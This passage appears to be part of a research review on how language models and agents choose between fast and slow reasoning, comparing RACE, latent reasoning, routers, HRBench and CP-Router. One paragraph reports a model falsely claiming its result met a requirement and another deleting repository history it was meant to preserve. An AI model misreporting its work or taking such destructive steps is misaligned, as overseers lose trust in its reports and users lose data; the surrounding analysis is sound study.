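| 1 | Search the kitchen first, then the workshop. | Go to the kitchen |
| 2 | There is no thermometer here, so the workshop is next. | Go to the workshop |
| 3 | The workshop is locked. The greenhouse may have instruments. | Go to the greenhouse |
| 4 | Here it is. The substance to measure is in the living room. | Pick up the thermometer |
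| 5 | Now take it there. | Go to the living room |

Testing turns 2 to 5 in order might give these falls in log probability:

| Reasoning deleted | Fall for the same turn's action | Largest fall for a later action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | Leave out |
| Turn 3 | 1.2 | 0.0004 | Put back |
| Turn 4 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | Put back |
| Turn 5 | 0.0007 | none | Leave out |

The reasoning on turn 2 is unnecessary because the plan from turn 1 already names the workshop. The locked door is new, so the model needs the reasoning on turn 3. Without it, the average token probability of the action might fall from 83% to 25%. Turn 5 depends on the reasoning from turn 4, because "take it there" doesn't name the room. A test of turn 4 alone would drop that reasoning, since an agent that sees a thermometer hardly needs a reason to pick it up. The agent should therefore think on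 turns 1, 3 and 4 and act directly on turns 2 and 5.

Cheng and colleagues first train the model to imitate runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, with the unnecessary reasoning removed. They then train it with GRPO, applying the same test to each of its successful runs. Where reasoning turns out to be unnecessary, GRPO doesn't reinforce it, and an extra training term makes the model more likely to close its reasoning section immediately. Failed runs go through ordinary GRPO.

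Besides ScienceWorld and WebShop, Qwen3.5-9B was also tested on AppWorld, where an agent does everyday jobs with simulated apps such as email and phone contacts, and on DeepSearch, where it answers factual questions by searching. In the table, ordinary training means imitating the full runs and then training with GRPO. Each entry gives the success rate and the average number of reasoning tokens per task.

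| Test | Ordinary training | RACE | AdaptThink | RACE's saving against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6%, 2,073 | 73.3%, 1,403 | 64.5%, 1,252 | 32.3% |
| WebShop | 52.0%, 2,702 | 53.4%, 535 | 44.6%, 748 | 80.2% |
| AppWorld | 65.3%, 3,545 | 65.1%, 1,900 | 68.7%, 2,381 | 46.4% |
| DeepSearch | 35.8%, 2,163 | 35.0%, 822 | 33.5%, 1,481 | 62.0% |

RACE scored within 1.5 points of ordinary training on every test, so it saved tokens with little or no loss of accuracy. Some of the savings came from acting without reasoning, which the trained agent did on 70% of its turns in ScienceWorld and more than half in WebShop and AppWorld. In DeepSearch it did so on only 6% of turns and saved tokens mainly by writing less when it did reason.

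AdaptThink, a simpler method that gives a bonus for skipping reasoning, solved 68.72% of AppWorld tasks, while RACE solved 65.13%. The difference is 21 tasks out of 585, which could be chance. AppWorld also had only 147 training tasks, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that this made the reinforcement learning less stable. Still, AppWorld is the only one of the four tests where RACE did not have a higher success rate than AdaptThink, and it is also the closest to office work.

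Large models may not need this kind of training. Without special training on these tests, GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved 91.1% of AppWorld tasks with 1,002 reasoning tokens each, about half of what RACE used. On ScienceWorld it scored 69.9%, close to RACE, with 793 tokens. Cheng and colleagues observed that several of the large models sometimes acted without any written reasoning.

The small model, however, soon lost the habit of skipping reasoning without continued training. After the imitation stage, the agent used 1,232 reasoning tokens per WebShop task. Further training with ordinary GRPO raised this to 2,670. When Cheng and colleagues kept the extra term for closing the reasoning section but let GRPO reinforce the unnecessary reasoning as usual, reasoning fell to 124 tokens per task and success dropped from 53.4% to 46.0%. So RACE depends on a balance between the two parts of its training.

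### Reasoning without words

An agent can also compute between actions without writing text. In Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning, the model begins each turn by choosing between ordinary written reasoning and a "latent" mode. In latent mode, a small added network converts the model's activations into a vector, a list of numbers that the model takes as input in place of a token. After four such steps, the model writes its action.

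In *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected the model's own successful runs, replaced all the reasoning with latent steps, and trained the model to produce the same actions. The vectors could take any form that led to the right action. They couldn't be trained by comparison with written reasoning, because text of varying length has no natural match in four vectors.

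The model then learned through GRPO when to use each mode. If *f* is the share of turns in latent mode, the reward is 1 + 0.3*f* for a successful run and −0.3*f* for a failed one. With three of every four turns in latent mode, the rewards are 1.225 for success and −0.225 for failure, compared with 1 and 0 when no turns are latent. Smaller reward terms encourage variety early in training and limit very long reasoning.

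The results differ a good deal between the two kinds of task they tried:

| Task and model | Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 7 billion parameters | Written reasoning only | 42.7% | 236 |
| | Latent only | 40.5% | 112 |
| | Choice of mode | 41.7% | 133 |
| Tool use, 4 billion parameters | Written reasoning only | 86.1% | 760 |
| | Latent only | 88.8% | 87 |
| | Choice of mode | 89.2% | 117 |

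Letting the model choose between written and latent reasoning cut tokens by 43.6% in search and 84.6% in tool use. Most of the tool-use reduction came from the original model's wordiness, since O1-Pruner, which only shortens the written text, reached 86.2% accuracy with 156 tokens. The choice added 1.2 points over latent reasoning alone in search and 0.4 points in tool use, so most of these turns didn't need written reasoning. Even with a single latent vector per turn, the model scored 40.6% in search and 87.4% in tool use. But the comparison had no version with zero vectors, so it's hard to tell how much the vectors contribute and how often the model could have acted without reasoning.

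On most of the search tests, the agent wrote out its reasoning more often on the first turn than later. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that each require several lookups, it used latent mode on 44% of first turns, 75% of second turns and 93% of turns from the fifth on. This fits CogRouter's pattern of planning first, then acting. On Bamboogle, another set of such questions, latent mode instead fell from 75% of first turns to 39% of second turns.

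Jung and colleagues take the greater use of written reasoning on harder tests as a sign of good judgment, but the scoring rule alone could produce it. If a run succeeds with probability *p* whichever mode it uses, its expected score is

*p*(1 + 0.3*f*) − (1 − *p*)(0.3*f*) = *p* + 0.3*f*(2*p* − 1)

Latent turns then raise the score only if *p* is above one half. An agent that usually fails scores higher if it writes out its reasoning, even if doing so never changes the result. The share of latent turns rose during this training only on the two search tests with the highest accuracy, roughly as the formula predicts.

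Latent reasoning also leaves nothing to read. Jung and colleagues recommend that developers keep written reasoning, or additional logs, where the stakes are high.

### Is a confident action a good one?

CogRouter gives the most credit to the level of reasoning that makes an action most probable. RACE drops reasoning when the action stays just as probable without it. Both methods use an agent's confidence in its next action as the sign that it has thought enough, so, like escalation, they can miss mistakes the agent is confident about.

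Both methods reduce the danger by measuring confidence only in actions from successful runs. One of Yang and colleagues' experiments suggests that this matters, at least on ALFWorld. When they replaced their measure with entropy, which shows how certain the model is in general, whatever action it took, success on ALFWorld fell from 92.5% to 79.0%. On ScienceWorld it fell by only two points, or four tasks out of 200.

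However, a successful run can still contain bad actions. If the agent looks for the thermometer in two wrong rooms before it finds the right one, CogRouter credits whichever level best supported going to the wrong rooms, and RACE also preserves the reasoning behind those detours. Even if the kitchen and the workshop are equally good places to start, RACE counts a switch from one to the other as a loss because it measures only the probability of the original action.

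Another weakness of CogRouter is that when the model rewrites its reasoning at each level, its prompt already contains the action and tells it to write reasoning that leads there. Wason and Evans saw something similar when people in the card puzzle gave reasons for cards they had already chosen. Such reasoning will tend to mention the action, which makes the action easy to predict. The test therefore measures how well the reasoning justifies a known action, not whether it would have led the agent to that action. This probably favors the longer levels, but the bias can't have been overwhelming, because Level 1 still became the most common choice.

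The more serious problem is what successful runs leave out. Where a quick, confident action is a disaster, the run usually fails, so the turns that would best teach an agent to distrust its first idea mostly end up in failed runs. Each method has trouble learning from those:

- CogRouter gives every step of a failed run the same blame, since sharing it out by confidence led the agents to stop reasoning on most steps.
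- RACE also blames every turn of a failure equally, so the agent gets no information about which turn needed more thought.
- ARES takes its labels from successful runs and, in its reinforcement learning, leaves out tasks that the agent never solves.
- Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning does penalize latent turns in failed runs, but it applies the penalty to the run as a whole.

None of the four studies reports how often a highly probable action was right. ScienceWorld would allow a direct test, because its hand-written solver provides the shortest solution to each task. Researchers could collect turns from both successful and failed runs, group them by the model's confidence in its action, and count how many actions in each group brought the task closer to completion. If actions with 95% probability were right about 95% of the time even in failed runs, confidence would be a sound basis for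 skipping thought.

The nearest evidence from outside these studies concerns how agents check their own work. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models on programming and command-line tasks at different effort levels. On a task called dna-insert, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the external test showed that it did not. The model's low-effort run passed. When GLM-5.2 cleaned up a code repository, it checked its work more at maximum effort than at a lower setting, but it failed because it deleted part of the history that it was supposed to preserve. The lower-effort run succeeded. The agentic tasks ran only once at each level, so luck may explain why the lower setting did better. But in both cases the agent checked its work and was still wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 also checked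 its work more at higher effort on tasks that it failed either way.

An agent's confidence in an action doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. In one of Cheng and colleagues' sample runs, a user asks the agent to email her birth certificate to her husband. The agent reasons about where to find the file, how to get the husband's address and what to write. It then sends the email, the only step the user can't undo, without further reasoning, because sending is by far the most likely action after a draft. Nothing went wrong in this case, but the agent would have sent the email to a wrong address just as quickly. SwiftSage's hand-written rule has an advantage here because it switches to the slow model before any critical action, however confident the fast model is. An agent could combine the two approaches by using a learned policy to decide when to think on most turns, but always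 thinking before an action it can't undo.

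## How reliable is the choice of mode, and what does it save?

A method for choosing modes is useful only if it beats always using the fast mode, always using the slow mode, and picking at random in whatever proportion fits the budget. Suppose the fast mode gets 50% of questions right with 1,000 tokens each, and the slow mode gets 70% right with 11,000. Sending half of the questions to each mode at random gets 60% right with an average of 6,000 tokens. A router that only matches this is no better than random choice, even though it uses 45% fewer tokens than always using the slow mode. A router misroutes a question when it uses the fast mode where the slow one was needed, or the slow mode where the fast one would have been enough.

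### Six models on five benchmarks

*HRBench* (May 2026) compares the ways of choosing a mode under the same conditions. Its 527 runs cover six open models with 2 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. The five benchmarks are MATH-500, the 30 AIME problems of 2025, 198 GPQA science questions, and two sets of programming problems, LiveCodeBench (167) and Codeforces (366).

The versions that need no training work as follows:

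- **Self-choice.** An instruction tells the model to answer simple problems directly, reason briefly about medium ones and reason thoroughly about complex ones.
- **Router.** In a short extra call, the same model rates the problem and picks full reasoning, no reasoning, or reasoning with a limit of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.
- **Escalation.** The model writes a complete fast answer. If the answer contains a word such as "wait", or if too many of its tokens have high entropy, the program discards it and starts again in slow mode. The token count includes both attempts.

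The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracy in percent followed by average tokens per question.

| Benchmark | Always slow | Always fast | Self-choice | Router | Escalation on words | Escalation on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.0, 9.1k | 86.8, 1.7k | 85.4, 6.5k | 85.8, 6.2k | 86.2, 7.8k | 84.8, 11.1k |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0, 23.1k | 53.3, 12.8k | 80.0, 20.2k | 73.3, 22.4k | 60.0, 32.2k | 63.3, 32.7k |
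| GPQA | 54.5, 15.9k | 53.0, 3.1k | 63.1, 12.2k | 52.0, 11.1k | 52.5, 15.0k | 55.6, 18.4k |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.6, 16.1k | 35.9, 5.0k | 29.9, 11.7k | 29.9, 15.1k | 37.1, 17.2k | 43.1, 20.8k |
| Codeforces | 23.5, 17.6k | 32.8, 4.8k | 29.5, 11.2k | 29.2, 16.8k | 35.8, 18.6k | 32.2, 23.0k |
| Mean | 50.9, 16.4k | 52.4, 5.5k | 57.6, 12.4k | 54.0, 14.3k | 54.3, 18.2k | 55.8, 21.2k |

The mean accuracies here are averages of the five scores in each column, because the averages printed in *HRBench* are about 10 points too low. For constant slow mode, for example, *HRBench* gives 40.9%, but the five scores average 50.9%. The error is the same size for every method, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

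Self-choice did best, scoring 6.7 points higher than constant slow mode with 24% fewer tokens. It scored 5.2 points higher than constant fast mode but used 6,900 more tokens per question, a gain of about 0.76 points per 1,000 extra tokens. A user who would give up five points to save 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier worked example, would therefore do better to always use fast mode. The AIME results are noisy because each of the 30 problems moves the mean by two-thirds of a point. Three problems account for two points of self-choice's lead over slow mode.

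*HRBench* also ran 12 published methods on this model. Sketch-of-Thought, a prompt that asks for terse notes in fast mode, averaged 52.9% with 3,500 tokens. It scored 69.7% on GPQA, the best of any method there, including those that choose between modes. RASC, which samples up to eight slow answers and looks for agreement among them, averaged 63.4% but used 83,000 tokens.

### Did slow answers run out of room?

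Oddly, the fast mode beat the slow mode on programming problems by 14 and 9 points, possibly because *HRBench* limits every response to 32,768 tokens. A model still reasoning at that limit fails because it has not written its program.

*HRBench* doesn't report how many responses reached the limit, but the averages are consistent with many having done so. If the LiveCodeBench responses that finished averaged 8,000 tokens, about a third of all responses must have reached the limit to bring the overall average up to 16,100.

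Two other results in *HRBench* support the same conclusion. A method called S1 gave the model a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, half the limit, which left room for the program. S1 wrote about as much text as constant slow mode but scored 43.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 21.6% for slow mode, and 35.2% on Codeforces, compared with 23.5%. The two methods scored the same on AIME and GPQA.

The other clue comes from escalation on entropy. It seems to have repeated nearly every LiveCodeBench problem in slow mode, since its fast attempts averaged 5,000 tokens and its second attempts averaged 15,800, almost the 16,100 of constant slow mode. Its accuracy should then have been close to the slow mode's 21.6%, but it was 43.1%. So the slow mode can do much better on these problems than its own scores suggest. Either the length limit or a fault in how the slow baseline ran could explain this,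 and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

This affects every comparison with constant slow mode. If the slow mode had matched S1 on the two programming benchmarks, it would have averaged 57.7%, level with self-choice and well ahead of the router. Self-choice would still use about a quarter fewer tokens than the slow mode, but it would no longer be more accurate.

### A simple rule beats the router

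The router examines each question separately. A much cruder rule is to choose one mode for each benchmark, whichever did better there. For Qwen3.5-9B, that means the slow mode for AIME and GPQA and the fast mode for the rest:

- Accuracy: (86.8 + 70.0 + 54.5 + 35.9 + 32.8) / 5 = 56.0%
- Tokens: (1.7k + 23.1k + 15.9k + 5.0k + 4.8k) / 5 = 10.1k

The untrained router scored 54.0% with 14,300 tokens, so the crude rule was more accurate and used about 30% fewer tokens. The rule also beat AdaptThink, the method with a bonus for skipping reasoning, which averaged 55.0% with 12,900 tokens in the same tests.

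The comparison favors the rule because its modes were chosen using the test results. A real system would have to learn the rule from earlier questions, and some of its choices would be wrong. The rule also benefits from the slow mode's poor results on code. Still, the rule depends only on the type of question, and a small classifier can usually tell a programming problem from a chemistry question. The router's judgments about individual questions did not make up for the rule's advantage. Self-choice scored 1.6 points higher than the rule but used 2,300 more tokens.

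The rule uses most of its tokens on GPQA and AIME. Using the fast mode on GPQA as well would lower average accuracy to 55.7% and token use to 7,500. On GPQA, the slow mode answered only three more of the 198 questions correctly than the fast mode, with responses about five times as long.

### Model size, subject and training

The best method differs from model to model. The next table shows the change in average accuracy, in points, and the change in tokens compared with constant slow mode. For the five other models, *HRBench* gives only averages, which may contain the same 10-point error, but subtracting one average from another removes any such error. Escalation here is the entropy version.

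| Model | Always fast | Self-choice | Router | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +6.9, −47% | +1.4, +10% | +2.2, −7% | +2.3, +33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.5, −66% | +6.7, −24% | +3.1, −13% | +4.9, +29% |
| gpt-oss-20B | −11.9, −96% | −3.5, −80% | −7.2, −54% | +0.4, +4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −24.5, −93% | −5.2, −39% | −12.3, −45% | −7.6, −26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671B | −3.7, −47% | +7.3, +3% | +1.5, −16% | +8.4, +31% |
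| Kimi K2.5, 1.1T | −1.6, −73% | +6.9, −17% | +3.9, −17% | +0.6, +16% |

In *HRBench*, self-choice lost 3.5 points of accuracy for gpt-oss-20B and 5.2 for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, although the paper describes it as a robust improvement in both accuracy and cost. These are also the two models whose fast mode is far less accurate than their slow mode, so wrongly choosing the fast mode lowers their accuracy more. Some users would still accept the loss for gpt-oss, since self-choice used a fifth of the tokens. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, always using the fast mode beat every method of choosing and used the fewest tokens.

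Rankings also change with the subject. For Qwen3.5-9B, self-choice scored 5 to 9 points higher than constant slow mode in mathematics, science and programming. Escalation on words scored 13.9 points higher than slow mode in programming, but 4.4 lower in mathematics and 2.0 lower in science. The programming gains all depend on that doubtful slow baseline.

Training the router saves many tokens but barely improves accuracy. *HRBench* tested this training only with Qwen3.5-9B, on mathematics problems. It trained the router with GRPO and left the model that answers the questions unchanged. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus up to 0.5 for brevity, and 0 for a wrong answer. Average token use fell 65%, from 14,300 to 5,000, while accuracy rose from 54.0% to 54.6%. Imitation training reduced the average to 9,900 tokens, and DPO reduced it to 8,000.

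The trained router also used slightly fewer tokens than using fast mode for every question, and its accuracy was 2.2 points higher. On AIME, it averaged 7,100 tokens with 73.3% accuracy, while fast mode averaged 12,800 tokens and slow mode 23,100. A router choosing only between those two modes would probably not have used so few tokens. The saving probably comes from its third option, reasoning with a limit of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. If so, much of the benefit came from adding a medium mode rather than from telling easy questions from hard ones.

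Self-choice needed 31% fewer tokens after GRPO training, again with almost no change in accuracy. *HRBench* reports that the trained model sometimes summarized when it should have worked through a problem, so it got some problems that needed four or more steps wrong.

### Automatic choice against a random mix

Lin, Chi and colleagues tested DualMindVLM, the image model with "Short Thinking:" and "Long Thinking:" prefixes, by letting it choose its mode, forcing it to use the fast mode, and forcing it to use the slow mode. With automatic choice, it came close to the slow mode's accuracy and used fewer tokens.

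A random mix of the forced modes is a harder test. On MathVista, the fast mode averages 76 tokens, the slow mode 221 and automatic choice 184. A mix that uses the slow mode for a share *s* of questions has the same average length when

76 + *s* × (221 − 76) = 184

This gives *s* = 0.745. The mix's expected accuracy is then 71.8 + 0.745 × (75.7 − 71.8) = 74.7%, compared with 75.6% for automatic choice. The same calculation works for the other benchmarks:

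| Benchmark | Forced fast | Forced slow | Automatic | Random mix, same length | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 71.8%, 76 | 75.7%, 221 | 75.6%, 184 | 74.7% | +0.9 |
| MathVision | 27.7%, 271 | 30.2%, 461 | 30.2%, 446 | 30.0% | +0.2 |
| MMStar | 64.4%, 59 | 65.9%, 160 | 65.3%, 121 | 65.3% | 0.0 |
| MMBench | 87.9%, 37 | 88.6%, 112 | 88.3%, 69 | 88.2% | +0.1 |
| ScienceQA | 86.1%, 51 | 87.5%, 141 | 87.2%, 98 | 86.8% | +0.4 |
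| AI2D | 83.1%, 47 | 84.1%, 135 | 83.8%, 104 | 83.7% | +0.1 |

Choosing the mode gains about 0.3 points on average over the random mix. These figures are approximate because nobody ran the random mix. The calculation interpolates between the measured averages for each forced mode as if they were exact, but rounding and chance could easily shift differences this small. Matching length also puts DualMindVLM at a disadvantage if it saves the slow mode for questions that need long answers, as a good chooser might, because its slow responses are then longer than the average slow response.

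The fast mode is nearly as accurate as the slow one on four of the six benchmarks, so even perfect choices of mode could add little accuracy on those four. DualMindVLM's saving comes mostly from having a good fast mode, and choosing between the two modes by coin toss would keep most of it.

Lin, Chi and colleagues also report that having two modes may reduce hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image. On HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 multiple-choice questions that each include "None of the above", DualMindVLM scored 71.7% and ThinkLite, the best of five rival models, scored 71.3%. If the two models' mistakes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.4 points or more about a third of the time, though Lin, Chi and colleagues call the margin clear. They did not run the benchmark on DualMindVLM with each mode forced, or on the same base model with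 ordinary GRPO training, so even a real lead might not come from the two modes.

### Judging difficulty in advance

A system that chooses a mode before it starts can base its choice only on the question. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) used three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to test seven ways of making this choice, most of them adapted from methods that decide when to stop reasoning partway through.

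Asking a model to judge in words which mode to use worked badly. One method asks a separate model whether the reasoning so far is enough, but no reasoning existed yet, so this method always chose the slow mode. Another asks the model to rate its own confidence. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the fast mode for 54.5% of questions based on this rating, and its accuracy was 29.3%, compared with 47.5% when it always used the slow mode and 19.2% when it always used the fast mode. This was worse than choosing the fast mode at random for the same share of questions, which would have given 0.545 × 19.2 + 0.455 × 47.5 = 32.1%.

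Methods that read the model's internal activations or token probabilities did better, but not reliably. With the smallest model, they all beat random choice. With the 7-billion-parameter model, even the best method sometimes did worse than random choice, although Tan and colleagues had picked the cutoffs by hand after seeing the results. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the choice hardly mattered because the fast mode used as many tokens as the slow one, and on AIME 2025 it averaged more (13,933 against 11,155).

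Commercial routers that choose between whole models have the same weakness. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in 14 settings, using 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. They compared each with a baseline of the same cost that split questions randomly between Google's cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's expensive Claude Opus 5 at high effort. No router beat the baseline. The closest, which Wang and colleagues had fitted to their own training questions, was 1.0 points behind, within the margin of error, and the worst was 10.5 points behind.

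They also measured whether harder questions went to stronger models, on a scale where +1 means always, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse. No router scored above +0.20. Many sent nearly all the questions from a given benchmark to a single model, regardless of difficulty.

A model that thinks more on AIME than on grade-school problems may only have recognized the kind of problem. Stronger evidence of good choices is a model that thinks more on harder problems within one benchmark. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* used the slow mode more at each higher difficulty level of MATH-500, and it beat both fixed modes of the original model at every level.

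Part of the trouble is that extra effort gains little on a nearly hopeless question, as in the earlier worked example. To show the same for a choice between two models, Wang and colleagues use the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

σ(θ − *d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − θ))

The gain from using a strong model instead of a weak one is σ(θ_strong − *d*) − σ(θ_weak − *d*). If the strong model has ability 2 and the weak one 0, the gain is 46 points for a question of difficulty 1. For difficulty −3 or 5, it is only 4 points, because both models usually succeed on the easy question and usually fail on the hard one. A router that maximizes accuracy for its cost therefore gains little by sending the hardest questions to the strong model.

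Wang and colleagues consider this a fault in how researchers score routers. They argue that users would want the stronger model to attempt a very hard question, and would ask it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. The cost formula for choosing a mode reflects the opposing view, that tokens spent on a near-certain failure are wasted. The two views differ on whether a failed attempt by the stronger model is worth more than one by the weaker model. Partial credit for incomplete answers could settle this for some tasks, but Wang and colleagues note that such credit is hard to assign.

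They also built a router that did follow difficulty, with scores of +0.20 to +0.40, but it was no more accurate than the random mix. The cheap model was only 1.6 points behind the expensive one overall, at 4% of the price, so choosing well between them could add little accuracy. Ten times as much training data did not improve the router's estimates of difficulty on types of question it had not seen. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a question can be only partly predicted from the question alone.

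Their 26 models include releases up to August 2026, and the largest model in *HRBench* is Kimi K2.5. Neither study covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out later. These newer models could be much better at choosing how much to reason than the models tested.

### Unfamiliar and reworded questions

Routers do worse still when questions differ from those in their training data. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) explains one way this happens. Many routers turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, find the most similar training questions, and pick the model that did best on them. The paper removes one benchmark at a time from the training data and tests the router on it.

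When the router could not match a question to others from the same benchmark, most of the question's 100 nearest neighbors came from a single other benchmark, which supplied 78% of them in one collection of tests and 84% in the other. These neighbors resembled the question in topic or format but were poor guides to which model to use. On a measure that subtracts cost from accuracy, the router scored 0.662 in the first collection and 0.753 in the second, compared with 0.662 and 0.758 for always using the best single model.

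Torti and colleagues then replaced the representation of meaning with the activations of a small language model as it read the question. The same simple router's scores rose to 0.701 and 0.773. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that internal states are a better guide than words, though the two collections consist of older models and benchmarks.

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) also suggests that the problem depends on the method. On three benchmarks absent from training, two established routers averaged 44.6% and 52.5%, while the largest model alone averaged 64.5%. On one of the three, a question-answering test, both routers scored below the smallest model. The paper's own router, BARP, averaged 66.1% across all three benchmarks.

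Small changes in wording can also change the choice. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that adding mathematical or programming keywords to questions about other subjects, such as writing and role-play, switched an average of 98% of them from the weaker model to the stronger one. So a customer who mentions an equation in passing could pay for the expensive model.

Within a single model, the first word can have the same effect. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) examines models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Responses that began with "Okay" or "Alright" tended to be long, with a lot of rechecking, while those that began with "To" were usually short and direct. When the first word wasn't forced, the models often responded in the wrong style. They tended to answer directly when asked for 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12, and making them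 begin with "Okay" improved accuracy on such questions by up to 60%. They also tended to reason at length when asked for the capital of a country, which made their answers worse.

Nguyen and colleagues trace this to training examples that show which path a solution took but not why. They tested this with a puzzle in which a model computes a chain of values and must pick the right branch at the start. After training on successful solutions alone, the model was as confident in wrong branches as in right ones, and rewording the puzzle without changing its meaning could change its choice. In a related experiment, half the training examples were in ordinary language and half in code. The model became very sure which form to use for each new problem when each training problem appeared in only one form, but its preferences stayed more balanced when every training problem appeared in both.

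DualMindVLM's training data resemble the first arrangement, since each question has one label, fast or slow. But its reinforcement learning lets it try the other mode, which may reduce the problem. Nobody has tested whether rewording the questions changes its choices.

### What a guarantee covers

Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Router*, offer a choice of mode with a mathematical guarantee behind it. Their router sends multiple-choice questions either to an ordinary model, which answers directly, or to a reasoning model. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible answers:

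1. The direct model answers a batch of calibration questions, for which the correct answers are known. Each question gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option, so a high score means the model was far off.
2. The router sorts the scores and takes a cutoff. With 99 questions and an allowed error rate α of 20%, the cutoff is the 80th smallest score.
3. For a new question, the set contains every option whose own score is at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.70, that means every option with a probability of at least 30%.
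4. If the set contains one option, the direct model's answer stands. If it contains several, the question goes to the reasoning model.

If the options have probabilities of 85%, 10%, 3% and 2%, the set contains only the first option, so the router keeps the fast answer. If the probabilities are 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%, the set contains two options, so the router chooses slow reasoning.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct option at least 1 − α of the time if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 calibration questions. This is because the new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80.

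But this guarantee covers the sets, not the choice of mode. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 questions have a set of one option and 500 have larger sets. With α at 20%, up to 200 sets may miss the correct answer, and all 200 could be sets of one. Then 40% of the fast answers would be wrong, and the guarantee would still hold. It also doesn't cover whether the reasoning model gets the other questions right.

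The guarantee no longer holds when new questions come from a different source than the calibration questions, and other routers also fail in this case. Su, Lin and colleagues also let the router set its own error rate by trying several values and keeping the one that best spreads the test questions across different set sizes. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the rate now depends on the test questions, so the original proof no longer strictly applies. The user also doesn't choose the rate, which could be high.

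The written procedure has another gap. It sends a question to the direct model when the set is no larger than a threshold, and an empty set meets that condition. If the options have probabilities of 28%, 26%, 24% and 22% and the minimum is 30%, the set is empty, so the question on which the model is least certain would get a fast answer.

CP-Router did fairly well as a practical router. With two 14-billion-parameter models on elementary mathematics, it scored 92.4% and saved 22.8% of the reasoning model's tokens. Choosing between the models at random, with the same saving, would score about 82.8%, because the direct model got 46.9% right. On the other five benchmarks for this pair, CP-Router beat random choice with the same saving by about 2 to 4 points. On GPQA, with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, it sent 54.7% of questions to R1 and was more accurate than either model alone.

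CP-Router probably beats random choice so clearly because its direct model is much weaker than its reasoning model, and because it chooses a mode only after the direct model has computed its probabilities. DualMindVLM's modes are much closer in accuracy, and it commits to one with its first words. Conformal prediction contributes less to CP-Router's result. A router that kept the fast answer when the top option had a probability of at least 70% scored 92.1% on elementary mathematics and saved 20.8% of tokens. CP-Router's advantage over that router is mainly that nobody has to choose the 70% threshold.

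A more useful guarantee would limit the error rate among the questions that get a fast answer. It would need calibration questions similar to those the system receives in use, and new ones whenever the questions in use change.

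## Can people see why a system chose one mode over the other?

DualMindVLM's "Long Thinking:" prefix shows which mode the image model used, but not what about the question called for long reasoning or whether a slightly different question would trigger the same mode. Even this label can mislead when the model reasons at length in fast mode.

People may be able to predict a system's choices without knowing the reasons for them. Someone might learn from experience that a router sends every programming question to slow mode, and predict its choices almost perfectly, without knowing whether it responds to difficulty or to the word "Python".

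### How readable are the criteria?

The criteria for choosing a mode differ a good deal in what they let people check.

| Criterion | Can people see the mode? | Can they predict the choice? | Can they explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length labels (DualMindVLM) | Yes, from the prefix | For training questions, by counting tokens | The label, but not the trained model's later choices |
| Next-word uncertainty (escalation) | Yes, the program can record each switch | Only once the fast text exists | Which token caused the switch, but not why the model was unsure |
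| Fall in action probability (RACE) | Yes, from the empty reasoning section | For recorded runs, by repeating the test | Which actions depended on the reasoning, in recorded runs |
| Reward-trained choice (AdaptThink) | Yes, from the first token | Only by running the model | No |

Escalation is the easiest to audit, because a fixed rule makes the switch. With the word triggers in *HRBench*, a reader can point to the "wait" or "hmm" that set off slow mode, though the list of words differs from model to model. Entropy triggers also leave an exact record, but high entropy can reflect a choice of wording rather than doubt about the answer. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "So", "Thus" or "Hence". The entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is over a one-bit threshold, so the system would switch to slow mode even though the model had no doubt about the answer.

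When a model learns to choose a mode through reward training, the public training formula explains a general tendency, such as AdaptThink's preference for skipping reasoning when both modes do equally well. For a single question, people can see only the probability of the first token. A probability of 51% for fast mode means the choice was close and 99% means it was clear, but the probability doesn't show why the model chose that mode. Researchers therefore have to study the reasons indirectly, by examining the model's activations or patterns in many choices, or by asking the model.

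### A direction from slow to fast

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025; not the SwiftSage team) examines the internal workings of four reasoning models, of which only Qwen3-8B came with a switch between modes. When a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered the MATH-500 problems, its 100 shortest responses averaged 262.5 tokens and its 100 longest averaged 24,389.2. As in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the short responses typically began with "To" or "First" and the long ones with "Okay" or "Alright".

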